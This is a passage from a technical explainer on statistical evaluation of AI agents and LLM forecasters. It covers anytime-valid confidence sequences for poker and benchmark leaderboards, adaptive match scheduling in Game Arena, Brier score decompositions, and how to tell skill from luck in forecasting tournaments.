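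In *AV-AIVAT*, Li and colleagues simulated a leaderboard whose operator checks the interval after every hand. They shifted their luck-corrected poker results so that each agent's averaged zero, then drew 5,000 at random for each of 2,000 imaginary entries. No entry had a real advantage or disadvantage, but the interval excluded zero at some point for 61% of them. Half of these false positives occurred within the first 59 hands. Limiting each entry to 1,000 hands reduced the rate only to 51%.

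Benchmark rankings have the same problem. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions. When the evaluator checked the ranking 200 times, standard methods produced at least one false conclusion about the order in 30 to 51% of runs, depending on the statistical test. With a single planned check, the rate was 3.3 to 3.6%.

### Intervals that hold at every look

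A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that satisfies

P(μ is inside the interval at every t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − α

Here μ is the true average, t is the number of results so far and α is the permitted error rate, usually 0.05. An evaluator can check the results after every hand and stop for any reason, because the guarantee holds whenever they stop.

The main version in AV-AIVAT is asymptotic, which means that its guarantee is approximate and improves as results accumulate. The interval extends a distance w on either side of the average so far:

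w = σ̂ × √[2(tρ² + 1)/(t²ρ²) × ln(√(tρ² + 1)/α)]

Here, σ̂ is the standard deviation of the results so far and ln is the natural logarithm. The evaluator must fix the constant ρ in advance, and it determines the sample size at which the interval is most efficient. By default, Li and colleagues set ρ² to 2 ln(1/α)/1,000, or about 0.006, which suits a test of around 1,000 hands. After 1,000 hands, w is 0.096σ̂, compared with 0.062σ̂ for an ordinary interval, so being able to check the results at any time makes the interval about 55% wider. After 100 hands, it is about twice as wide as an ordinary one.

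When Li and colleagues used this version as the stopping rule in their simulation, it gave false positives in 10.4% of entries, far below 61% but still twice the intended rate.

### The exact version and its floor

Exact confidence sequences rest on a betting argument. Suppose a gambler with one unit of money bets against a proposed value for the true average, at odds that would be fair if the value were right. If it is right, the gambler has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40 units, however long the betting lasts. The evaluator can therefore reject the value once the gambler reaches 40 units. One gambler bets that the true average is higher and another that it is lower, so the total error rate is at most 5%.

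The empirical-Bernstein version in AV-AIVAT works in this way. It requires a limit B that no result can exceed in either direction, and it lets the gambler stake at most half the money on each result. This puts a floor under the width of the interval:

w ≥ 4B × ln(2/α)/t

With the 200-big-blind stacks in the poker tests, B is 200 and results can range from −200 to +200. An error of 1 big blind in the proposed average is 1/400 of that range. With half the money at stake, the gambler's fortune grows by at most about 1/800 per hand on average. Reaching 40 units requires total growth of ln 40 ≈ 3.69, which takes about 3.69 × 800 ≈ 2,950 hands. Reducing the variance can't lower this number.

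The limit also has to be proved rather than inferred from the data. Raw results can't exceed 200 big blinds, but nobody has proved a limit for corrected results, because the corrections depend on estimated values. The largest corrected result in the data was 154, but a later hand could exceed 200. Li and colleagues therefore don't claim an exact guarantee for corrected hold'em results. For Leduc hold'em, they proved a limit of 117 chips by checking every possible hand.

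The range is less of an obstacle on ordinary benchmarks, where every score lies between 0 and 1. Khosravi and Huo used the same kind of bets to build exact confidence sequences for ranks, and tested them on stored results for 395 language models. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the method needed 6.2% of the full evaluation to settle whether each model belonged in the top three. It could drop most models early because they were far from third place. For the 20 highest-scoring models alone, it needed 31%.

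### What the savings in poker hands mean

Li and colleagues replayed the results of 15 language-model agents in random order and recorded how many hands each interval took to narrow to ±1 big blind per hand. With the asymptotic version, raw results needed a median of 74 times as many hands as corrected ones. With the exact version, they needed only 1.37 times as many, because the evaluation couldn't stop before about 2,950 hands even with corrected results.

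An interval of ±1 big blind per hand is ±100 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). In the GTO Wizard test, an agent that folded every hand lost 64.6 bb/100, so an interval this wide can't distinguish that agent from one that breaks even.

The 74-fold figure also depends on a rule that no run could stop before its 30th hand. At that point, the formula reaches ±1 if the standard deviation so far is below 0.86 big blinds. The corrected results probably met this condition in most replays, since they reached ±0.5 after a median of 56.5 hands, which requires a standard deviation of about 0.75. If so, the 74-fold figure is roughly 2,200 raw hands divided by the 30-hand minimum.

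Over thousands of hands, the standard deviation is higher, at least 1.3 big blinds judging by the standard errors in the PokerSkill results. Very large pots are rare, so the first few dozen hands often contain none, which makes the interval too narrow. This may explain part of the 10.4% false-positive rate, and taking the first look later would probably lower it.

A more useful target is ±5 bb/100. If corrected results have a standard deviation of 1.5 big blinds, a fixed-size test needs about 3,500 hands and the asymptotic sequence about 9,200. The exact version would need at least 59,000, even if someone proved that B = 200 holds for corrected results. At this precision, the correction would still reduce the number of hands needed by far more than 1.37-fold, because raw results are so noisy that their variance, rather than the floor, would determine the stopping time. The estimated reduction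 is roughly 17-fold, using the rule of thumb in *AV-AIVAT*.

### Learning from past hands only

The model behind AIVAT's luck estimates can learn during the match, but only from earlier hands.

In the earlier example with two equally likely cards, the agent wins 3 with the good card and loses 1 with the bad one, for a true average of +1. Suppose the model starts with a value of 0 for both cards, and the evaluator wrongly updates the model on each hand before scoring that hand. If the good card comes, its value becomes 3, the average value over both cards becomes 1.5, and the corrected result is 3 + 1.5 − 3 = 1.5. If the bad card comes, its value becomes −1, the average becomes −0.5, and the corrected result is −1 − 0.5 + 1 = −0.5. The two results average 0.5, half the true average. The correction removed part of the agent's winnings because the model's values depended on which card came.

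Now suppose the first hand had the good card and the evaluator uses the updated values, 3 and 0, only from the second hand on. The second hand's corrected result is 3 + 1.5 − 3 = 1.5 with the good card and −1 + 1.5 − 0 = 0.5 with the bad one. These average +1, the correct value.

Learning during the match can reduce the number of hands needed. In a Leduc experiment, Li and colleagues started with a poor model of the opponent. Reaching ±0.1 chips took a median of 3,078 hands when the model stayed fixed, 2,280 when it learned from past hands, and 1,786 with perfect values.

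### Scheduling matches in Game Arena

Kaggle's Game Arena now adds new models continuously, and playing every pair equally often would be expensive. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, describe a scheduler that reduces the number of matches between pairs whose order already looks clear. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a strength θ and predicts that

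P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The fit finds the strengths that best explain the results, counting a draw as half a win. A mild penalty on strengths far from zero keeps them finite when an agent has won every match. One unit of θ equals about 174 Elo points. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) used the same model for its rankings.

About every four minutes, the scheduler does the following for each game:

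1. It fits the model to all finished matches.
2. For each pair, it calculates its confidence in the order, q = Φ(|θᵢ − θⱼ|/SE), where SE is the standard error of the gap and Φ converts a number of standard errors into a normal probability.
3. If q is 0.95 or less, it keeps the pair's full match target. Above that, it keeps a share equal to 1 − [(q − 0.95)/0.05]³.
4. It requests the matches still needed to reach the target.

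For example, a gap of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.25 gives a confidence of q = 0.977, and the pair keeps 84% of its target. At q = 0.99, it keeps 49%. If q later falls, the target rises again.

Across 39 models and ten games, the scheduler used 147,015 matches instead of 384,200, or 62% fewer. This reduced the cost from about $3.8 million to about $1.4 million. Pairs of models within 40 Elo points of each other played 96% of their maximum number of matches, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 16%. A counting error made the scheduler stop too early in the two team games, but it also used 62% fewer matches in the other eight games.

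### What repeated looks do to the ratings

The scheduler's 0.95 threshold is less strict than it sounds. Because q doesn't depend on which agent is ahead, it would exceed 0.95 for two equal agents about 10% of the time in a single check, and the scheduler checks every four minutes. These false positives have a limited effect because the scheduler cuts targets gradually, so a pair at 0.96 still keeps 99% of its target.

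The leaderboard's 95% intervals average about ±7 Elo points. They come from a bootstrap that treats the number of matches between each pair as fixed, although that number depended on the results. When early luck exaggerates a gap, the scheduler cancels matches that might have corrected it, but when luck hides a gap, the pair keeps playing. Gaps between pairs that stopped early will therefore tend to look too large, and the intervals may contain the true ratings less than 95% of the time.

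Plomecka and colleagues describe q as a "scheduling signal rather than a calibrated posterior probability" and call the match targets and the cutting rule operational heuristics. They don't report how often the leaderboard intervals contain the true ratings under this scheduler. They could measure this in their simulations, where the true strengths are known.

Their checks of the order are more reassuring. In simulated tournaments, the scheduler correctly ordered 99.87% of pairs with q above 0.95, although most of those pairs were far apart. They also replayed the scheduler on a complete chess tournament of 6,120 games between 18 models. It needed 1,462 games on average and ordered 98.9% of pairs the same way as the full tournament, compared with 97.9% when the same number of games was split evenly across pairs. But its ratings were no closer to the full tournament's, with a typical error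 of 36 Elo points compared with 34 for the even split.

The choice of matches can also shift ratings in ways that more data won't fix. In another simulation, Plomecka and colleagues removed each model and let the scheduler reinsert it. The three top models ended up 61 to 71 points below their published ratings, many times the width of their intervals. A single rating can't capture how a model's strength varies across the ten games, so the rating depends on how many close and lopsided matches the model plays. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes more generally that different ways of choosing pairs can produce different scores and rankings even with unlimited data.

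I trust Game Arena's broad order more than its error bars. Between the 23-model and 39-model releases, none of the 15 unchanged models moved more than one place relative to the others. For stricter guarantees, Khosravi and Huo point to a 2026 method by Gu and colleagues that gives valid ranks every time the evaluator checks the results, even if the evaluator chooses which pair to compare next as results arrive.

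### What to publish after an early stop

Other people can recheck an early stop without playing any new hands if the evaluator publishes:

- every corrected result up to the stop, in order, with missing or invalid hands marked;
- the stopping rule, the target precision, the first hand at which stopping was allowed and the hand at which the test stopped;
- the confidence level, the type of confidence sequence and all its constants, including ρ or B;
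- the proof of the limit B, if the evaluator claims an exact guarantee;
- the probabilities and values behind the corrections, with a record of when the values changed;
- the code that calculated the interval.

Small changes to the code can break the guarantee. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a simplified algorithm that is easy to program, with a warning that it is not in general a valid confidence sequence.

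In the leaderboard simulation, Li and colleagues rechecked all 1,227 false claims at the hand where play had stopped. The asymptotic sequence rejected 1,226 of them and the exact one rejected all 1,227. But a rejected claim may still be true. When they gave the entries a real advantage of 10 bb/100, the ordinary interval led to a claim for 97% of them, but the asymptotic sequence confirmed only 1.4% of those claims at the same hand. When play continued for up to 5,000 hands, the asymptotic sequence detected the advantage in 81% of entries. An evaluator whose claim fails the recheck should therefore play more hands if the budget allows.

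## Splitting a Brier score into its parts

The luck corrections used in poker require known probabilities, but nobody knows the true probability that two countries will sign a ceasefire by March. An evaluator can still split a forecasting agent's Brier score into one part that depends only on the questions and two that depend on the forecasts.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and an agent that always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25.

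### Why honest forecasts score best

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose an agent believes that an event has probability q but states p. Its expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q, so the agent does best by stating its belief.

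Some natural-looking scoring rules fail this test. If the score were the absolute difference, an agent that believed 0.6 would expect a score of 0.48 for answering honestly and a better score, 0.40, for answering 1, so it would exaggerate. Counting correct yes-or-no predictions isn't enough either. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasts of 0.6 and 1 for an event whose true probability is 0.6. Both count as "yes" and are right 60% of the time, but their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40.

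The Brier score is one of many proper scoring rules. Another is the log score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which penalizes confident mistakes much more severely. Any proper rule can fail to reward honest forecasts if the prize isn't proportional to the score. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, points out that in a winner-takes-all tournament, a forecaster in second place near the end has a reason to exaggerate and hope for luck.

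### Murphy's decomposition

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the standard split in 1973. Sort N forecasts into groups so that all nₖ forecasts in group k state the same probability pₖ. Let oₖ be the share of events in the group that happened and ō the share overall. The algebra above, with oₖ in place of q, gives the group's average score:

(pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ)

The last term is the variance of the outcomes within the group. The variance of all the outcomes, ō(1 − ō), equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between them. Averaging over the groups, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) does in its derivation, therefore gives

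Brier = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

where

uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

resolution = sum over groups of (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)²

calibration error = sum over groups of (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)²

Resolution is high when events happen much more often in some of the forecaster's groups than in others. Calibration error is low when events happen as often as the forecaster says. Murphy called calibration error "reliability", although a lower value is better.

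Suppose two forecasters answer the same 20 questions, and ten of the events happen:

| | Low group | Middle group | High group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Says 0.2 five times, 1 event happens | Says 0.5 ten times, 5 happen | Says 0.8 five times, 4 happen |
| B | Says 0.4 five times, none happens | Says 0.5 ten times, 5 happen | Says 0.6 five times, all 5 happen |

For B, the resolution is (5 × 0.5² + 10 × 0² + 5 × 0.5²)/20 = 0.125, and the calibration error is (5 × 0.4² + 10 × 0² + 5 × 0.4²)/20 = 0.080.

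| | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.250 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.205 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.080 | 0.205 |

A user can take A's probabilities at face value. B is better at telling likely events from unlikely ones but is far too cautious. Recalibrating B by replacing its 0.4 with 0 and its 0.6 with 1 would cut its score from 0.205 to 0.125. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that calibration error and resolution are both differences between two scores. The calibration error is the original score minus the recalibrated score (0.205 − 0.125), and the resolution is the score for always stating the base rate minus the recalibrated score (0.250 − 0.125).

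Recalibrating B so strongly on this evidence would be rash, though, because five independent events that each have a probability of 0.8 will all happen 33% of the time.

### What the split removes

Uncertainty depends only on how balanced the outcomes were. MacKay compares a place where it rains on 50% of days with one where it rains on 10%. A forecaster who states the local frequency every day scores 0.25 in the first and 0.09 in the second, with equal skill in both.

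Raw scores from different question sets are therefore not comparable, and subtracting uncertainty doesn't fully fix this. A set of 50 near-certain events and 50 near-impossible ones has the same uncertainty, 0.25, as a set of 100 coin tosses with 50 heads, but almost anyone can get high resolution on the first set and nobody can on the second. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events.

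Yang and colleagues run Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and the price serves as a probability. On a set of events dominated by sports, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.179 and the market had 0.188. On a smaller set split equally among four topics, GPT-5 scored 0.128 and the market 0.149. Both scores were much better on the smaller set because the questions were different.

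When all the agents answer the same questions, the uncertainty term is the same for each of them, so removing it can't change their ranking. The other two terms help explain the ranking, but they still contain luck because both depend on which events happened.

### Small groups inflate both remaining terms

If events in a group have a true rate of πₖ, the observed share oₖ has a variance of πₖ(1 − πₖ)/nₖ. On average, this variance adds to the squared gap between the stated probability and the observed share, so the calibration error comes out too high by

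(1/N) × [sum over groups of πₖ(1 − πₖ)]

Resolution rises by nearly as much as the reliability term, so the Brier score is unaffected. The inflation in reliability grows with the number of groups and shrinks with the number of questions. With ten groups spread evenly from rare events to near-certain ones, it is about 0.005 for 350 questions and 0.001 for 1,500.

Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, address this bias. The correction uses two quantities:

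c = sum over groups of (nₖ/N) × oₖ(1 − oₖ)/(nₖ − 1)

u = ō(1 − ō)/(N − 1)

The correction subtracts c from the calibration error, subtracts c − u from the resolution and adds u to the uncertainty. The three corrected terms still combine to give the Brier score.

For forecaster A, c is 0.034 and u is 0.013, so the resolution falls from 0.045 to 0.024 and the calibration error from 0 to −0.034. A true calibration error can't be negative, so the estimate means only that these 20 forecasts show no sign of miscalibration. B's resolution barely changes, from 0.125 to 0.124, because the formula estimates zero noise for a group where every event had the same outcome. The correction works on average over many samples but can be badly off in one this small. It also can't be used on a group with only one forecast.

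Resolution and calibration error also depend on how the evaluator groups the questions. If all 20 questions are in one group, A and B both have a resolution of 0 and a calibration error of 0. If every question is its own group, both have a perfect resolution of 0.25 and a calibration error of 0.205.

Agents rarely repeat exact probabilities, so evaluators usually sort forecasts into ranges such as 0 to 0.1 and use each range's average. Stephenson (2008) notes that early studies grouped forecasts by the exact probability issued, which is what the formula assumes. With ranges, the three terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, and the remainder is the variance of the forecasts within ranges minus twice their covariance with the outcomes.

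*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) also gives a version without ranges. It uses isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve of event frequency against forecast probability. This avoids arbitrary boundaries, but the curve still fits the luck in the outcomes, so small samples remain a problem.

### Skill scores against a base rate or a market

A skill score compares a forecaster with a reference:

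skill score = 1 − forecaster's Brier score/reference's Brier score

If the reference forecast is always the base rate observed in the question set, its Brier score equals the uncertainty term. The skill score is then (resolution − calibration error)/uncertainty, which is 0.18 for both A and B.

This reference is unfairly hard to beat because it uses the exact base rate, which nobody knows until the questions resolve. Dividing by its score also changes how much a given error lowers the skill score. A calibration error of 0.01 lowers it by 0.04 when half the events happen, but by 0.11 when a tenth of them do.

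MacKay warns that a skill score can also stop being proper. Suppose the reference forecast is 0.1, the agent believes 0.5, and the evaluator divides the agent's Brier score by the reference's on each question. The divisor is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 otherwise, so the agent's errors count far more when the event doesn't happen. The agent then expects its best score from reporting about 0.01 instead of 0.5. Averaging both scores over many questions before dividing makes this distortion small, and subtracting the scores instead of dividing removes it.

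A market price is a harder reference to beat, since it changes with the news and reflects how predictable each question is. But an agent that sees the price can match the market without any skill by copying it. The result also depends on when the forecasts are made. In Prophet Arena, several language models beat the market when they forecast long before an event resolved, but fell behind it as resolution approached. Yang and colleagues exclude forecasts from the last three hours, when access to breaking news matters more than reasoning.

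### Better scores with lower resolution

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, a September study, tested six models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models saw only the question, with no news or market price. These are their results on questions that resolved from June 30, 2025 onward:

| Model | Brier score | Base-rate reference | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
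| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.216 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.216 | −0.08 |

All four Claude models clearly beat the base rate, Qwen 32B was indistinguishable from it, and Qwen 7B was clearly worse. In paired comparisons, Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.1 by 0.009 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.017), while the two Sonnet models were too close to rank. Sonnet 4.6's training data run to January 2026 and could include the outcomes of about 480 of these questions, but it didn't beat Sonnet 4.5.

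The paper gives Murphy's split only for Opus, without stating which version:

| | Resolved by the end of 2024 | Resolved from June 30, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Calibration error | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

A 0.018 drop in uncertainty more than accounts for the 0.014 improvement in Opus's raw score on the newer questions. Opus was better calibrated on these questions but worse at telling which events would happen, and its skill score fell from 0.11 to 0.10. Its resolution may have been higher on the older questions because it had seen some of the outcomes in training. The changes in resolution and calibration error are each only about two standard errors.

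Li and colleagues also conclude that the topic affects scores more than the choice among leading models does. Opus 4.1, for instance, scored 0.102 on 34 geopolitics questions and 0.205 on 243 sports questions. But these are raw scores, and the paper doesn't give the base rate for each topic. If one in eight of the geopolitical events happened, a forecaster who always said 0.125 would have scored 0.109.

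### Two ways to beat the market

If an agent and the market forecast the same questions, uncertainty cancels out of the difference between their scores. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, use this to split an agent's edge, which is the market's Brier score minus the agent's:

edge = (agent's resolution − market's resolution) + (market's calibration error − agent's calibration error)

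The paper illustrates it with simulated agents that each make about 350 forecasts. The agents are named after real models, but no real model took part. The first three agents start from the true probabilities with some error, and the last two follow the market price with added noise.

| Simulated agent | Gain from resolution | Gain from calibration | Leftover from grouping | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
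| 1 | +0.0072 | −0.0028 | +0.0005 | +0.0049 |
| 2 | +0.0054 | −0.0044 | +0.0031 | +0.0041 |
| 3 | +0.0006 | +0.0028 | 0.0000 | +0.0034 |
| 4 | +0.0004 | −0.0007 | −0.0012 | −0.0015 |
| 5 | −0.0104 | +0.0016 | +0.0011 | −0.0077 |

Agent 1 beats the market through resolution, and agent 3 does so mainly through calibration. The agents also rank differently on calibration than on total score. Agent 1 has the best total score but only the fourth-best calibration, while agent 5 has the worst total score but the second-best calibration.

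None of this would be convincing with real agents at this sample size. The three positive edges have standard errors of about 0.0036, so none is clearly above zero, and most of agent 2's edge is in the leftover. Small groups also inflate apparent resolution by as much as the effects themselves. A sixth agent that guessed at random had an apparent resolution of 0.0091, although its true resolution was zero. With ten groups and 350 questions, chance alone would produce an apparent resolution of about 0.006.

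Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect real markets to be almost perfectly calibrated, so that forecasters could beat them only through better resolution. Prophet Arena's results cast some doubt on this expectation. Yang and colleagues compared 23 model versions with the market on 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025. They measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average absolute gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over ten groups, whereas Murphy's term squares the gaps.

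| Forecaster | Brier score | Rank | ECE | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.184 | 1 | 0.042 | 4 |
| Market | 0.187 | 3 | 0.069 | 19 |
| o3 | 0.188 | 5 | 0.030 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.193 | 9 | 0.061 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 11 | 0.041 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 20 | 0.060 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 24 | 0.165 | 24 |

The market came third on the total score and 19th on calibration, so it was probably better than most models at separating likely events from unlikely ones. The published figures don't allow an exact split, because the Brier score weights each event equally while the ECE weights each contract equally, and some events have many contracts. The models also saw the market's prices, so they could start from its forecasts and adjust them.

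The Brier scores near the top have margins of error of about ±0.006, so the order of the first several places is uncertain. The ECE figures have no published intervals. DeepSeek-R1's last place on both measures is much more certain than o3's first place on calibration.

### Bias, information and noise

An agent that gives different answers to the same question is usually both less calibrated and worse at separating likely events from unlikely ones, so its inconsistency affects two terms in Murphy's split. The bias-information-noise model (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021, *Bias, Information, Noise*) treats random variation as a separate component.

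The model assumes that each question has a hidden, normally distributed variable, and that the event happens if this variable is above zero. The forecaster bases its probability on a signal that is also normally distributed. Three parameters describe the signal:

- Bias is the distance between the signal's average and the hidden variable's average, which makes forecasts too high or too low overall.
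- Information is the covariance between the signal and the hidden variable.
- Noise is the part of the signal's variance that has nothing to do with the event.

The model estimates how much each parameter contributes to the difference in expected Brier score between two sets of forecasts, such as those of trained and untrained forecasters. It identified noise reduction as a key source of better accuracy in four years of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, according to slides from the business school INSEAD (2023).

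These components depend on assumptions that Murphy's split doesn't need. The hidden variables have to be roughly normal, and one set of parameters has to describe all the questions. An agent that knows a lot about politics and nothing about sport gets a single information value that fits neither topic.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues applied the model to language models. They trained five copies of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, rewarding each with a different proper scoring rule, and tested them on 965 new questions with five answers to each. The last three columns show how much each component reduced the Brier score compared with the untrained model, as a percentage of that model's estimated score.

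| Training reward | Brier score | ECE | Bias | Noise | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Beta(2,8), which stresses low probabilities | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Beta(8,8), which stresses the middle range | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |
| None | 0.1861 | 0.110 | – | – | – |

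The Brier-trained model ranked first on the Brier score but fourth on calibration, while the log-trained model ranked second on the Brier score and first on calibration. Both improved by an estimated 10% in total, with the Brier-trained model gaining more from information and the log-trained model gaining more from lower noise.

Each row comes from one training run, so Turtel and colleagues trained the Brier and log versions again with three seeds each. The log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 compared with 0.1662, so the original order could have come from seed luck. Their average ECE was also lower, 0.043 compared with 0.066, but the worst log-trained run was less well calibrated than the best Brier-trained one. The Brier-trained models still had more information, and the log-trained models still had less noise. The paper puts the probability of each difference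 above 99.9%, but that figure depends on the model's assumptions and on only three training runs per rule.

The difference matters to a user who can ask an agent the same question several times. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) found that simple averaging of human forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. In the original training runs, taking the median of five answers lowered the Brier-trained model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627. The Brier-trained model improved more, as its larger noise component would predict.

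## Telling a good forecaster from a lucky one

Murphy's decomposition describes a whole set of forecasts. MacKay gives an identity for a single question that isolates luck. If the event has true probability p, the forecast is q and the outcome X is 1 or 0, then

−(X − q)² = −p(1 − p) + (2q − 1)(X − p) − (q − p)²

The left side is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so higher is better. Multiplying out both sides and using X² = X shows they are equal.

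The first term is the unavoidable loss, and the last is the loss from a lack of skill. Together they equal the expected score worked out earlier. The middle term is luck, which averages zero because X averages p.

Luck affects the score more when a forecast is further from 0.5. The luck term is zero for a forecast of 0.5, but at 0.9 luck raises or lowers the score by 0.8 times the difference between X and p.

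Suppose every question has even odds and a forecaster is always off by 0.1, saying 0.4 or 0.6. This error worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score by 0.01 per question. Luck has a standard deviation of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 per question, ten times the size of that penalty. Over 100 questions, the standard deviation of the average luck falls to 0.01. The forecaster therefore beats a perfect one whenever luck is more than one standard deviation above average, which happens 16% of the time. Over 400 questions, luck must be more than two standard deviations above average, which happens about 2% of the time.

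### A test for two real forecasters

Nobody knows p for a real question, but there is a limit on luck that holds for any p. If two forecasters say q and r, their Brier scores on a question differ by

(r − X)² − (q − X)² = (r − q)(r + q − 2X)

Only X is random, so the variance of this difference is 4p(1 − p)(r − q)². Since 4p(1 − p) is never more than 1, the variance is at most (r − q)². Over N independent questions, the standard deviation of the difference between the two average scores is therefore at most

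δ/√N

where δ is the root-mean-square difference between their forecasts. With δ = 0.1 and 100 questions, the limit is 0.01, so a gap of 0.02 is good evidence that one forecaster is better on those questions. The ordinary paired standard error also allows for luck in which questions came up.

The test needs many questions because skill has a small effect on the score. A perfect forecaster's expected lead over one who is off by δ is only δ². At even odds, detecting that lead 80% of the time takes 7.85/δ² questions, or about 785 for δ = 0.1 and 3,140 for δ = 0.05. Collecting the outcomes is also slow. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a proper test on future events can take months or longer.

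MacKay applied this reasoning to his own win in his mathematics department's 2010 World Cup tournament, which covered 64 matches. He won by 0.002, but his rule of thumb calls for a margin of about 0.02, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky. He estimated that the top 15 to 20 players could be ranked only to within three to five places.

### Questions with a shared cause

Forecasting questions often depend on the same events. *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* gives the example of infection rates in several countries. The correction for related tasks applies here too. With groups of m questions and a correlation of ρ between the score differences within a group,

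effective N = N/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If 100 questions fall into 20 groups of five, with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 within each group, they provide about as much information as 33 independent questions. The gap needed for δ = 0.1 then rises from 0.02 to 0.035.

A weak correlation across the whole set can reduce the effective sample size just as much. For example, an agent that leans toward "no" will gain on most questions in a year when few of the events happen. If every pair of questions has a correlation of 0.02, then 100 questions provide only as much information as 34 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would provide only as much as 50.

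Evaluators can reduce the overcounting of related questions by giving them less weight or averaging them first. Prophet Arena's 1,367 events include 72,136 separate contracts, and its Brier score averages the contracts within each event. Treating all the contracts as independent could make the error bars about seven times too narrow. But several events may involve the same team or politician, so the number of independent observations is probably below 1,367.

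### Why the winner is often not the best

The best forecaster will usually beat any given rival but may have little chance of beating all of them. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a tournament in which 300 contestants answered 100 questions. The typical error in their probabilities rose evenly from 0 for the best contestant to 0.3 for the worst. A contestant with an error of 0.10 beat one with an error of 0.15 in 78% of one-on-one comparisons. Yet the winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the very best contestants never won.

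The best contestants make almost the same forecasts and so get almost the same score, which means the group has little more chance of an exceptional result than one person would. Less accurate contestants' scores are worse on average but vary more. If all the questions have even odds, a perfect forecaster scores exactly 0.25. Contestants who randomly say 0.4 or 0.6 average 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The luckiest of 100 such contestants will typically score about 0.235, which is better than the perfect forecaster's score.

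The full paradox appears only when the best forecasters are close to perfect. When Aldous raised the range of errors to 0.15–0.45, more accurate contestants won more often, although the winner was still less likely to be among the very best than most people would expect. Aldous's model also assumes that contestants make independent errors. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so one of them is less likely to get lucky alone. This effect is probably strong in Prophet Arena, where every model receives the same search results and prices.

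A good way to check whether a winning forecaster was skilled or lucky is to test them on new questions. Aldous cites research on superforecasters, who were chosen for their top results in forecasting tournaments and stayed highly accurate two years in a row. If they had only been lucky, their scores would have fallen back toward the average, as shrinkage predicts.

### Prizes that reward exaggeration

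Suppose one question is left, the odds are even, and a contestant trails the leader by 0.2 in total Brier score. The leader will say 0.5 and score 0.25. If the contestant also says 0.5, the contestant will lose. If the contestant says 1 instead, they have a half chance of scoring 0, which is enough to win, even though this worsens their expected score from 0.25 to 0.5.

Leaders also have a reason to misreport their probabilities. Near the end of the 2010 tournament, MacKay switched to more cautious probabilities to protect his lead. He then noticed that the new probabilities almost matched the bookmakers' odds, which his closest rival had been submitting all along.

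MacKay's remedy is to collect all forecasts in advance. This stops contestants from reacting to the standings, but a winner-takes-all prize still rewards exaggeration. If winning requires a score below 0.24 on 100 even-odds questions, an honest forecaster who knows the odds can't win, while one who randomly says 0.4 or 0.6 on each has about a 2% chance.

### When forecasters answered different questions

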